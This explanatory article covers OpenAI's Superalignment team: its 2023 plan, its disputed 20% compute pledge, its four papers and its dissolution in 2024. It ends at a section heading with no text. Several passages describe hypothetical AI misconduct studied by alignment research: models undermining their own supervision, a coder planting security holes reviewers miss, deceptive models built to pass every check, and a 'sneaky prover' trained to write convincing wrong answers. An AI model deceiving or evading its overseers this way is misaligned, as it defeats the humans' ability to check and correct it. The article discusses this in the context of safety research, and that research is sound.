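# OpenAI's Superalignment Team and Its 20 Percent Compute Pledge

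## The July 2023 announcement: the goal, the plan and the pledge

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced the Superalignment research team on 5 July 2023 in the blog post *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, 2023). The team, which they led, aimed to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the work. It disbanded the team ten months after the announcement. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that it never received the promised share (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024).

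Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what the people responsible for it intend. Superintelligence is an AI system much smarter than humans, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a single system about as capable as a person across most tasks. The Center for AI Safety explained in its newsletter on the announcement that AGI is mainly about breadth of ability. Leike and Sutskever wrote that they chose the term "superintelligence" to stress a much higher level of capability. They thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to the disempowerment or even the extinction of humanity. The compute OpenAI pledged is processing capacity, mostly specialised chips called GPUs that companies use to train and run AI models.

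OpenAI's main alignment method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the answer they prefer from several the model gives, and training then pushes the model towards answers like it. Leike did not expect this to keep working. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours in August 2023 that the method assumes the person can tell which answer is better, which is mostly true for chatbot replies but not for a large program that nobody fully understands. In that case the rater rewards whatever looks right, and the model may learn to avoid only the mistakes people notice.

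Some of this damage was already visible in ordinary models. Raters reward a model for repeating their own false beliefs, and they cannot reliably reward it for stating facts they don't know. Leike's more worrying case was a coding model that plants the kind of security hole its training has shown people to miss. In the July post, he and Sutskever concluded that current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". They added in a footnote that other assumptions might also fail, including the assumption that models cannot detect and undermine their own supervision.

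### An AI system that does alignment research

OpenAI planned to first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use vast amounts of compute to run it at scale and let it work out how to align more capable successors. Training models to do alignment research was already one of three lines of work on Leike's earlier alignment team at OpenAI, along with training models on human feedback and training them to help people evaluate, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

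Leike described the automated researcher in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview from the same month as the announcement. He pictured AI systems taking over alignment work task by task rather than employee by employee. If they did 99% of the tasks, the same human staff could get through roughly a hundred times as much research, and at 99.9%, roughly a thousand times as much. Some of those tasks are ordinary machine learning engineering, such as running an experiment and reading the results, and Leike expected the rest of the field to automate them anyway. The team cared about the vaguer tasks, such as deciding which experiments would improve oversight. It had about 20 people in July 2023, and Leike thought it unlikely to pass a hundred within the four years, expecting the growth to come instead from "millions of virtual people".

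Leike said the team's job was to make an automated machine learning researcher trustworthy enough that people could believe its alignment research. Many readers thought the plan was to build a very good one, but he said somebody would do that whether or not OpenAI did. Trustworthiness is a serious requirement because a system that writes alignment papers could recommend techniques that would leave it, or a later system, with more power, and a human reader might not find the flaw. The three technical parts of the plan all address this problem.

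The team first needed a training signal for tasks that people judge badly. It planned to use scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. In its simplest form, one model writes a program, a second model points out a bug, and the person only has to confirm that the bug is real. The method relies on evaluation being easier than generation, much as choosing a good smartphone is easier than making one. OpenAI had some evidence from a randomised trial the year before, in which critiques from a GPT-3.5 model helped people find 50% more flaws in a summarisation task.

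To measure such help on tasks where nobody knows the right answer, Leike suggested planting errors. Researchers put a subtle flaw into a response, show people either the original or the flawed version at random, and count how often they catch the flaw with and without assistance. They can also train a model to tell sound responses from flawed ones, and separately ask a model of the same origin to write critiques. If the trained classifier picks out the flawed responses far more often than the critiques mention the flaw, then information inside the model is not reaching the human. Leike called this the discriminator-critique gap, and he would have found a large one very worrying.

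People cannot inspect everything, even with help, so the plan also called for research on generalization, or how training on problems people can check carries over to problems they cannot. In the toy version Leike described, researchers sort a dataset into questions that a small model gets right and questions that it gets wrong. They train a large model only on the first group and test it on the second. The team published a paper on a closely related question in December 2023.

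The next step was validation, which Leike wanted to keep strictly separate from training because a model trained on the tests would learn to pass them. One kind of check is an automated search for bad behaviour, which the post calls robustness, and the other is automated interpretability, a search for signs of trouble inside the network. OpenAI had already made a first attempt at automated interpretability. GPT-4 was given data on when each of some 300,000 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model, became active, and it wrote an explanation of what the neuron responded to. It then predicted the neuron's activity on fresh text from the explanation alone, and the accuracy of those predictions determined the explanation's score. Leike admitted that the explanations were, on average, not very good, though one identified a neuron that responded to things related to Canada. The method was attractive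 because it covers the whole network and can be scaled up with more compute.

The last part was a stress test in which researchers would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether the other methods detected them. Leike did not want to train a model to escape from the laboratory, in case it succeeded, so the hidden goal would be something harmless, like running a Python command that does nothing. He compared it to hiring someone to test a building's security, where the intruder only has to get inside and shake your hand. The team would learn how hard it is to produce a consistently deceptive model that still passes every check.

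Leike gave a rough timetable on AXRP. After two years, the team should have a good sense of which techniques would align the automated researcher, with mostly engineering left to do. After three years, the automated researcher should be mostly finished if models had become capable enough, and the team would spend the fourth year on aligning superintelligence itself. He thought the four-year deadline was ambitious but achievable, and that meeting it would still be useful if AI moved fast.

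Leike and Sutskever wrote in a footnote that, to succeed, the team would have to find a solution and convince other machine learning and AI safety researchers, with evidence and arguments, that it was real. They wrote that they were "not guaranteed to succeed" and hoped that, if they failed, their findings would let others plan appropriately. Leike said on AXRP that the team would have to tell the public if it missed the goal. He put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually align superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. He noted that success within four years was a harder question; its probability on a play-money prediction market was 15%.

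### The wording of the pledge

Leike and Sutskever stated the pledge twice, in different terms. In the opening summary, they wrote that OpenAI was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Most people would take "this effort" to mean the team. Further down, they wrote that the compute would go over four years to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". There they called the team the "chief basic research bet" and said they expected many other teams to contribute. Under this second wording, OpenAI could keep its promise while giving the Superalignment team much less than the full 20%, as long as other groups used the rest on the same problem.

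Leike favoured the broader reading. When Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours interview, said that the team might have about the most compute per person anywhere, Leike replied that the compute was "allocated to solve the problem, not necessarily for this particular team", and that another group that was good at scaling might spend a lot of it. But Nat McAleese, a member of the team, advertised the 20% on Twitter as a huge quantity of GPUs "per person", in a thread that the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*.

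Both wordings limit the pledge to compute secured by July 2023. Leike explained that this included everything OpenAI had access to or had on order, but not anything it might buy later. News reports soon left out this limit. The South China Morning Post dropped the words "to date" and wrote of 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", and TIME later described the pledge as 20% of the company's "total computing resources".

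The post also gives no unit for measuring the compute. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. Suppose OpenAI had secured exactly 100 chips by July 2023, and a chip-year is one chip running for one year.

| Reading | Chips in years 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|
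| 20% every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 chip-years |
| 5% every year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 chip-years |
| Most of it in the last year | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 20 chip-years |

The readings differ by a factor of four because "compute" can mean a stock of machines or an amount of work. If OpenAI had 100 chips, setting aside a fifth of them for four years would provide 80 chip-years of work. A fifth of the work that all 100 chips do in one year would be 20 chip-years, however OpenAI spread it out. The first reading of "dedicating 20% of the compute" seems more natural, but the post doesn't rule out the second.

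The timing of the compute matters as much as the total. If the team had received one chip a year until the final year, it would have had almost nothing during the two years when Leike planned for it to solve the research problems, and nobody could have shown a breach until the pledge period was nearly over. There was a case for providing more compute towards the end. Leike told 80,000 Hours that no current alignment method was ready to run at scale, and the team would need the most compute once it had an automated researcher to run. That supports increasing the allocation over time, but it hardly justifies 1% in the early years.

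A fixed amount of compute also becomes a smaller share of the total as the company grows. If OpenAI goes from 100 chips to 1,000, the 20 pledged chips are 2% of the total. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power actually grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, which would reduce a fifth to a little over 1%. The result is similar for electrical capacity. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* gives 0.2 gigawatts for 2023 and a projected 1.9 for 2025, and a fifth of the 2023 figure is about 2% of the 2025 figure. The true share would be somewhat higher, because the pledge also counted chips on order in July 2023.

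One of Wiblin's listeners had raised this point. Leike answered that the pledge should be compared with other spending on alignment, not with OpenAI's spending on more capable models, and on Twitter he called it the largest investment in alignment ever made. On AXRP he said the number had to be big enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but small enough that the company could still train frontier models. He said that whether alignment kept its 20% as new chips came in would depend on "how things go". He was fairly optimistic that the team could get more compute if it had a good use for it, but OpenAI had not promised this.

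### Mowshowitz's doubts and Leike's answers

Mowshowitz went through the announcement almost line by line within days and liked a good deal of it. He called it "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower". He recognized that compute secured to date is not the same as future compute, but still thought the amount was far more than anyone had expected. He was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan itself.

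Mowshowitz objected that an AI system able to do alignment research at a human level is very likely an AGI, and can also do research on making AI more capable. The plan would therefore begin by building the kind of system it was meant to make safe. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, made much the same objection to Reuters, saying that you have to solve alignment before you build human-level intelligence. Mowshowitz added that human level is a narrow target, because systems below it would be useless for alignment research and systems above it would be out of control.

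In the comments under Mowshowitz's post, Leike repeated that the team was not trying to create the capabilities, only to be ready when they arrived. He also argued that the window was not so narrow, because language models were moving fairly slowly through the human range. He placed GPT-4 at about the level of a well-read undergraduate, though far better than people at translation and much worse at arithmetic. He expected a period in which models would be very useful for alignment research without being vastly smarter than their overseers. He told Leahy that alignment is not all or nothing, and that aligning a human-level system well enough to get help from it is much easier than solving the problem for good.

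They disagreed more fundamentally about what happens after that. Mowshowitz argued that if people align system A, A aligns B and B aligns C, small errors pile up, as in a game of telephone. Leike accepted that he had no idea how to align a system vastly smarter than humans, and told 80,000 Hours that perhaps nobody alive could do it. But he argued that people only have to align the next model generation. A trustworthy system as smart as they are should then be able to help align the generation after it, and the process can repeat with each new generation. He likened this to the first compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Engineers wrote a minimal one by hand and used it to build a better one, which nobody considers circular. He also denied that errors must be passed down the chain. If a model suggests an improvement to RLHF, people can judge the suggestion and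 use it to train a new model, which benefits from the idea without inheriting the old model's faults.

This is a good reply if people can judge the suggestion. A programmer can test a compiler on programs whose output is known. Alignment research has no known answers to check against, as Leike acknowledged on AXRP when he observed that experts disagree even about which directions are promising. The argument therefore depends on his premise that evaluation is easier than generation. Mowshowitz's best point was that it does not help much if evaluation is easy 99% of the time, because a deceptive system would do its damage in the remaining 1%. Leike's own example of chess supports the premise only in part. Anyone can see who has won a finished game, but he conceded that it can be very hard to tell who is winning one in progress.

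Mowshowitz also worried that developers who look for bad behaviour during validation and remove what they find will end up selecting for behaviour they cannot find. Leike thought this depended on how hard they select. If interpretability researchers see one model a week and only pass or fail it, at most one bit of information a week leaks from their tools into the training process. That seems right for a slow process run by people, but it is less reassuring for the automated searches in the July plan, which could produce results much more often.

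The psychologist Geoffrey Miller demanded a binding commitment that OpenAI would give up research on more capable models if the four years ended without a solution, but the July post contains none. Leike told 80,000 Hours that in this situation the leading laboratories should get together, put more resources into alignment and slow down, but that the decision would not be his. Mowshowitz would have welcomed a commitment to halt, though he was more afraid that OpenAI would wrongly think it had succeeded. He said he bet against the team on the prediction market partly because he trusted its members not to fool themselves.

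Much of this argument depended on the step from human-level to superhuman systems, which remains in doubt. In an interview recorded in June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thought AI companies' alignment plans might work. But according to Tom Reed's summary of the conversation, there is still no compelling evidence that they will keep working through that transition.

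## What the team published

The Superalignment team released its first paper on 14 December 2023, five months after the announcement. The paper addressed the generalization part of the July plan. Three more papers by groups within the team came out in June and July 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team.

### A weak model in place of the human supervisor

Nobody in 2023 could observe people supervising a superintelligence, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied an analogy in which a small language model stood in for the human and a much larger one for the superhuman system. A footnote credits the work to the team's generalization group and marks ten of the twelve authors as primary, all except Leike and Sutskever.

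Each task took three training runs. The researchers trained the small model on correct answers, which made it a mediocre supervisor, and had it label a fresh set of examples, mistakes included. They then trained the large model, called the student, on those flawed labels alone. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, and they called its score the strong ceiling. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

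PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student trained on its labels gets 72%, and the same student trained on correct labels gets 80%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels.

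Training rewards the student for reproducing its supervisor's labels, errors included, so it isn't obvious that the student should outperform the supervisor. Burns and colleagues reasoned that a large model learns most of what it needs during pre-training, the initial stage in which it is trained to predict huge amounts of text. A model that can write complicated code should already represent internally whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to draw out that knowledge rather than teach the task.

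The models were untuned members of the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pre-train as the smallest. The team turned 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into two-way choices and tested the models on them. It also used chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, and OpenAI's own data for training ChatGPT's reward model. A reward model predicts which of several responses people will prefer, and RLHF uses its predictions as the training signal.

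Students beat their supervisors in almost every combination of sizes, but by very different amounts. On the language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In chess, they recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when the two models were close in size. Results were worst in reward modelling, the task closest to real alignment work, where students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

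The team's best method on the language tasks was an auxiliary confidence loss. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small, and in ordinary fine-tuning it grows when the student departs from the supervisor's label. The team added a term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own answer, even when that answer contradicts the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), reported that GPT-4 trained this way with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for small students, and it did not work on the ChatGPT preference data.

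The confidence loss seems to work by reducing imitation. Under plain training, students often agreed with their supervisors more frequently than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of the mistakes. They copied fewer when trained with the confidence loss. But the method relies on the student usually being right when it disagrees with its supervisor. That assumption is reasonable for GPT-4 answering science questions, but with a superhuman system whose aims are in doubt, supervision is supposed to establish whether it is true.

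The team also ran the first direct test of bootstrapping, the idea behind Leike's compiler comparison. A small model labelled data for a somewhat larger one, which labelled data for the next, and so on up to the largest. This clearly helped in chess, where small steps had worked better than large ones, but it brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. The results gave the idea some support, but not where it mattered most for Leike's plan.

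Reward modelling improved when the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which responses people had preferred. This raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by roughly 10–20%. They could reach 30–40% by also stopping the training at the best moment, but finding that moment required the correct answers, which human supervisors of a superhuman model would not have.

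Burns and colleagues acknowledged that the analogy fails in places. One problem, which they called imitation saliency, is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so a superhuman model trained on human labels might learn to give the answer a human would give. GPT-4 had no comparable practice in imitating small models, so the results may have been too optimistic. Another problem, which they called pretraining leakage, is that GPT-4 had probably read questions much like those in its tests, along with people discussing the answers. Superhuman knowledge would not appear in human text and might be harder to elicit. As a partial check, they used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise image models that had seen no labels in pre-training, and these models still did much better than AlexNet. They added that nobody knew how developers would build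 superhuman models, which might generalize quite differently.

The experiments also omitted the step in RLHF that worried Leike. The team measured how accurately its reward models predicted people's preferences, but did not train another model against them to see whether it would exploit their errors. No student model had an incentive to conceal its knowledge. Average performance on test questions also cannot resolve Mowshowitz's objection about rare but damaging deception.

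### What later studies found

Studies in 2025 and 2026 mostly support the idea that the strong model draws on its pre-training. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which the weak model's labels bring out features that the strong model has already learned.

Other work gives the supervisor a larger role. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tries to explain how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% and reach 75%. It attributes the gain to combining the supervisor's training on correct answers for the particular task with the student's broader knowledge. The researchers tested this on 12 pairs of openly available models and 15 of the original language tasks. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) offers a similar theory, in which the teacher supplies an easy but specialised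 skill and the student keeps harder, more general skills from pre-training. If this is right, some of the gain in 2023 came from the supervisor's expertise, not just from drawing out what GPT-4 had already learned. People supervising a superintelligence could hope for the same benefit only where they still have knowledge it lacks.

Training the student for too long has turned out to be a general problem. Burns and colleagues had seen students improve at first and then get worse as they fitted the supervisor's errors, sometimes before finishing one pass through the data. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found the same pattern in a formal model with plentiful data, where the student corrects the labels early on but overtraining can undo the gain. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on weak-to-strong generalization and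 traces its limits to overfitting and to a weak model that is inaccurate or misjudges its own certainty. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that more decisive predictions by the student promote this generalization, which gives a theoretical reason for the confidence loss to work.

The evidence is less encouraging when the gap between supervisor and student is large, which matters a great deal for superintelligence. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reported much larger improvements when a model with 7 billion parameters learned from another of the same size than when it learned from one with 1.5 billion. This result fits the 2023 chess results better than those on the language tasks, and it favours many small steps over one large one, provided that errors do not build up along the way.

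*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) acknowledges that a misaligned weak model can pass its misalignment on to the strong one, but the researchers had no suitable data to investigate this. Relying less on weak labels is a partial defence. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a classifier estimates whether the strong model already knows the answer to a question. If so, the model trains on its own answer instead of the supervisor's. A classifier trained on a single set of science questions worked to some extent on other subjects and difficulty levels. But like the confidence loss, the method relies on trusting the strong model.

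### Grants for outside researchers

OpenAI released the code for the 2023 experiments and, on the same day, launched a $10 million grant programme for work on aligning superhuman systems. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, the programme was a partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Applicants didn't need previous experience in alignment. The topics included weak-to-strong generalization, scalable oversight and interpretability, which could be used to build an AI lie detector.

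Only part of the $10 million came from OpenAI. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote, without giving a source, that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation. Collin Burns had promised more than $2 million in prizes in a talk previewing the paper, but according to a note on the transcript of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, that money went into the grants instead.

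### Looking inside GPT-4

OpenAI announced the team's interpretability work on 6 June 2024. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) tried to split GPT-4's internal activity into features that people can understand. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each seems to represent many concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes the activity at one point in the model using a few features from a very large set, then rebuilds the activity from them. The team's version keeps only the strongest features for each piece of text and sets the rest to zero. Its largest autoencoder had 16 million features, one of which responded to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. Large autoencoders tend to waste capacity on features that never become active. Without countermeasures, the share of inactive features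 was as high as 90% in some of the team's tests, but the team reduced it to 7% in its largest autoencoder.

When the researchers put the reconstructed activity back into GPT-4, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. An older measure would have given a score of 98.2%, but it compares the reconstruction with removing the activity altogether, which does so much harm that even a bad reconstruction looks good. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledged that many of the features followed no clear pattern, and that a full map might need billions or trillions of them.

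The July plan had called for automated interpretability, and the paper partly corrected OpenAI's earlier work on it. Gao and colleagues showed that the method OpenAI had used to score explanations of GPT-2's neurons was too generous. One feature became active only at the end of phrases like "don't stop", yet the explanation that it responded to every "stop" scored well. Catching such errors with GPT-4 was extremely expensive, so they used a cheaper method that recognises only simple patterns of words. They had a better way to find features, but still no dependable way to check automatically what the features meant, let alone search them for signs of trouble.

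The team's interpretability group did the work, according to a footnote, which lists Gao as the primary contributor and Tom Dupré la Tour, Henk Tillman and Jeffrey Wu as core contributors. In the acknowledgements, Gao and the other contributors thank Leike and Sutskever for leading the team and David Farhi for supporting the work after those two had left.

### Models that criticise code

Scalable oversight produced the plan's most practical result. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes comments on errors in code. The main difficulty was judging the critiques, which they solved by planting errors, much as Leike had suggested on AXRP. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had found it in a review. The team asked them to check that an existing critic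 model missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was fairly easy because they knew about the bug, and the team used the rankings to train the critic with RLHF.

CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On this code, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. For naturally occurring bugs, the reported preference is 63%, but the paper's abstract gives this as a preference over human critiques, while OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives it as one over ChatGPT's critiques. The critic was also useful outside code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When it raised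 a problem and a person checked, the person agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer gave answers rated "flawless" a similarly low rating 6% of the time.

The critic also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Teams of a person and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so the people helped mainly by rejecting false alarms. That is useful, but it becomes harder as the code gets harder, and the code in these tests was short. The experiment also didn't test whether better reviews lead to a better model. McAleese and colleagues assumed they would, because training one model with assisted reviewers and another without would have cost too much. OpenAI said it was starting to bring similar critics into its RLHF work.

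The paper credits the team's scalable oversight group and marks five authors as equal contributors: Nat McAleese, Rai Pokorny, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, Evgenia Nitishinskaya and Maja Trębacz. Leike is the sixth author, with a note that he did the work while at OpenAI.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

The last of the four papers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), also belongs to scalable oversight. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that are easier to review, instead of giving the reviewer more help. They first showed the need for this by training a model only to get grade-school maths problems right. It became more accurate, but its working became hard to follow. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution made nearly twice as many errors on its solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier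 Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

In the game, a large model called the prover plays two roles. As the helpful prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince a much smaller model, the verifier, and as the sneaky prover, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that do so. The researchers then retrain the verifier on data that includes the new solutions, so that the same tricks stop working, and repeat the process. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions even though the training had used no human ratings of clarity. The helpful prover's accuracy improved about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues called a "legibility tax."

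The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. The researchers could not rule out poor settings as the cause, but they suspected that a verifier can be too weak to check the work. If so, the method would fail if a superintelligence were too far ahead of people. It also needs correct answers during training, which are available for grade-school maths but not for alignment research. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, a later proposal, addresses the loss of accuracy by training one model only to solve the problem and using a separate "translator" to rewrite the solution in a form that a weaker system can check.

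Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Yining Chen led the project, which the paper credits to the team's "Superalignment Games" group. According to footnotes, three of the other authors, Harri Edwards, Yuri Burda and Leike, did the work while at OpenAI.

### The parts of the plan without a paper

None of the four papers covers the automated search for bad behaviour or the stress test with deliberately misaligned models. The sneaky prover, which Kirchner and colleagues trained to deceive, came closest to the stress test. But it gave wrong answers to school maths problems when instructed to, and its main purpose was to improve the verifier. The team published no answer to Leike's question of how hard it is to train a deceptive model that passes every check.

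## The compute shortage and the end of the team

A source familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that a shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The public heard about the shortage in May 2024, when both leaders resigned in the same week and OpenAI dissolved the team. By then, Sutskever had been away for six months, after taking part in a failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

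### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI announced on Friday 17 November 2023 that its board had fired Altman and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would run the company in the meantime (Fortune, 2023). Sutskever sat on the board and gave Altman the news. The board had voted 4–0 for the dismissal, according to the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra (2026).

Sutskever explained himself two years later, in a sworn deposition for a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's founders. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but had to wait until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. The independent directors then asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying persistently and setting executives against one another.

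In the memo, Sutskever also accused Altman of lying to Murati in a dispute over the safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. He had heard this from Murati, who also supplied most or all of his screenshots, and he admitted he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. The complaints he described under oath were about Altman's honesty and management, not about the Superalignment team's compute.

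Sutskever had not expected OpenAI's employees to feel strongly either way, but hundreds of them said they would leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, which had offered them all jobs. Over the same weekend, the board discussed a proposal for Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever opposed it. He then wrote publicly that he regretted his part in Altman's firing, and five days after the firing, he and the rest of the board voted to bring Altman back. He told a court in 2026 that he had feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI.

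Sutskever lost his board seat and, according to Kahn's sources, never returned to work. Some reports said he was leading the team remotely alongside Leike, but the sources said he had no access to its research and no say in its direction after Thanksgiving. They also said he had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to win arguments over compute. Leike was left to run the team and make its case to an executive group that Sutskever had just tried to overthrow.

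### Two resignations and a reply

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024 in a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced. He called OpenAI's progress "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman, Brockman and Murati. In his deposition, he said he left because he had "a big new vision" that seemed better suited to a new company. He has not publicly given the team's compute as a reason.

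Leike gave very different reasons. His last day was Thursday 16 May, and on Friday he published a thread on X, which CNN (2024) reported. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's "core priorities" for some time and had "reached a breaking point". He said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". For the past few months his team had been "sailing against the wind", and its research had become increasingly difficult. He said the team had sometimes struggled for compute, but gave no figures. He also urged OpenAI's employees to act with the gravity their work called for, and said he believed they could change the company's culture.

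News of the team's dissolution came out the same day. Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024) that OpenAI would fold the team's work into broader research efforts. The company told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was reassigning them.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on X. They thanked him and agreed that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing", strong security and "harmony of safety and capabilities", and argued that empirical understanding could help guide the way forward. In the passages Kahn quoted, they neither confirmed nor denied that the team had been short of compute.

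Kahn took the reply to mean that OpenAI would focus more on testing models under development and less on theoretical ways to make future models safe. "Theoretical" is a little unfair to the team, whose papers mostly reported experiments on existing models. The disagreement was more about which dangers to address first. A tight feedback loop works well when testers can recognise a fault and developers can fix it before the next release. Leike had set up the team to deal with models whose faults people would not recognise, and more of the usual testing does not solve that problem.

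OpenAI's record on testing was also in dispute. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) cited sources who said staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before its launch. OpenAI demonstrated the model the same week as the two resignations.

### What Kahn's sources said about the compute

Kahn published his report on 21 May 2024, four days after Leike's thread. It remains the most detailed account of how OpenAI handled the pledge. His half-dozen sources said the team received an allocation far below 20% through OpenAI's regular compute budget, which the company reassesses every quarter.

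Researchers who need more GPUs between the quarterly meetings can ask for "flex" compute beyond their budget. The sources said that OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down such requests from the Superalignment team. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati answered Kahn's questions, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

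Quarterly budgeting was a weak way to carry out a four-year promise because the team had to compete every three months with groups whose work would bring in money much sooner. The pledge could protect the team only if a senior person insisted on it each time, which makes the sources' remark about Sutskever's political capital plausible.

Ordinary rationing, in which product launches usually took priority, would explain the refusals just as well as revenge for the attempt to oust Altman. Murati's role makes revenge less convincing, because she had provided the evidence against Altman in Sutskever's memo. Meyer also describes her as often having to settle arguments between safety-minded researchers and the commercial side of the company.

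Nobody gave Kahn a number for the compute the team received. The "1% or 2%" in his report is one source's example of how OpenAI might have spread the compute over the four years, not a measurement. The same source said that OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the 20%.

The lack of a number weakens the report only a little, because all of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. The pledge used that same baseline, so the company's later growth cannot explain the gap. A stronger objection is that the sources described only one team, while the pledge, on Leike's reading, also covered alignment work by other groups. They also described only ten months of a four-year pledge, and OpenAI could in principle have provided the rest later.

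The team kept asking for more GPUs between budget meetings, on top of a budget already well short of the promise, which suggests it had experiments it wanted to run. These refused requests count against another argument OpenAI could have made, that the team would need most of its compute later, once it had methods to run at scale.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the problems started. Five said that access to compute got worse after the board crisis, which fits Leike's complaint about "the past few months". One said that the team had these problems from the beginning. A shortage that began in November would look like the result of a power struggle, while one that began in July would suggest that OpenAI announced the pledge without budgeting for it.

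But the two accounts overlap a good deal. Even the five who blamed the crisis agreed that the team had never come close to its 20%, which would include the four months when Sutskever was still at work and had influence. The crisis may well have made the shortage worse, but it cannot explain why OpenAI had not provided the promised share before then, unless the company was planning to build up to it, and no source mentioned such a plan.

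### Why the sources were anonymous

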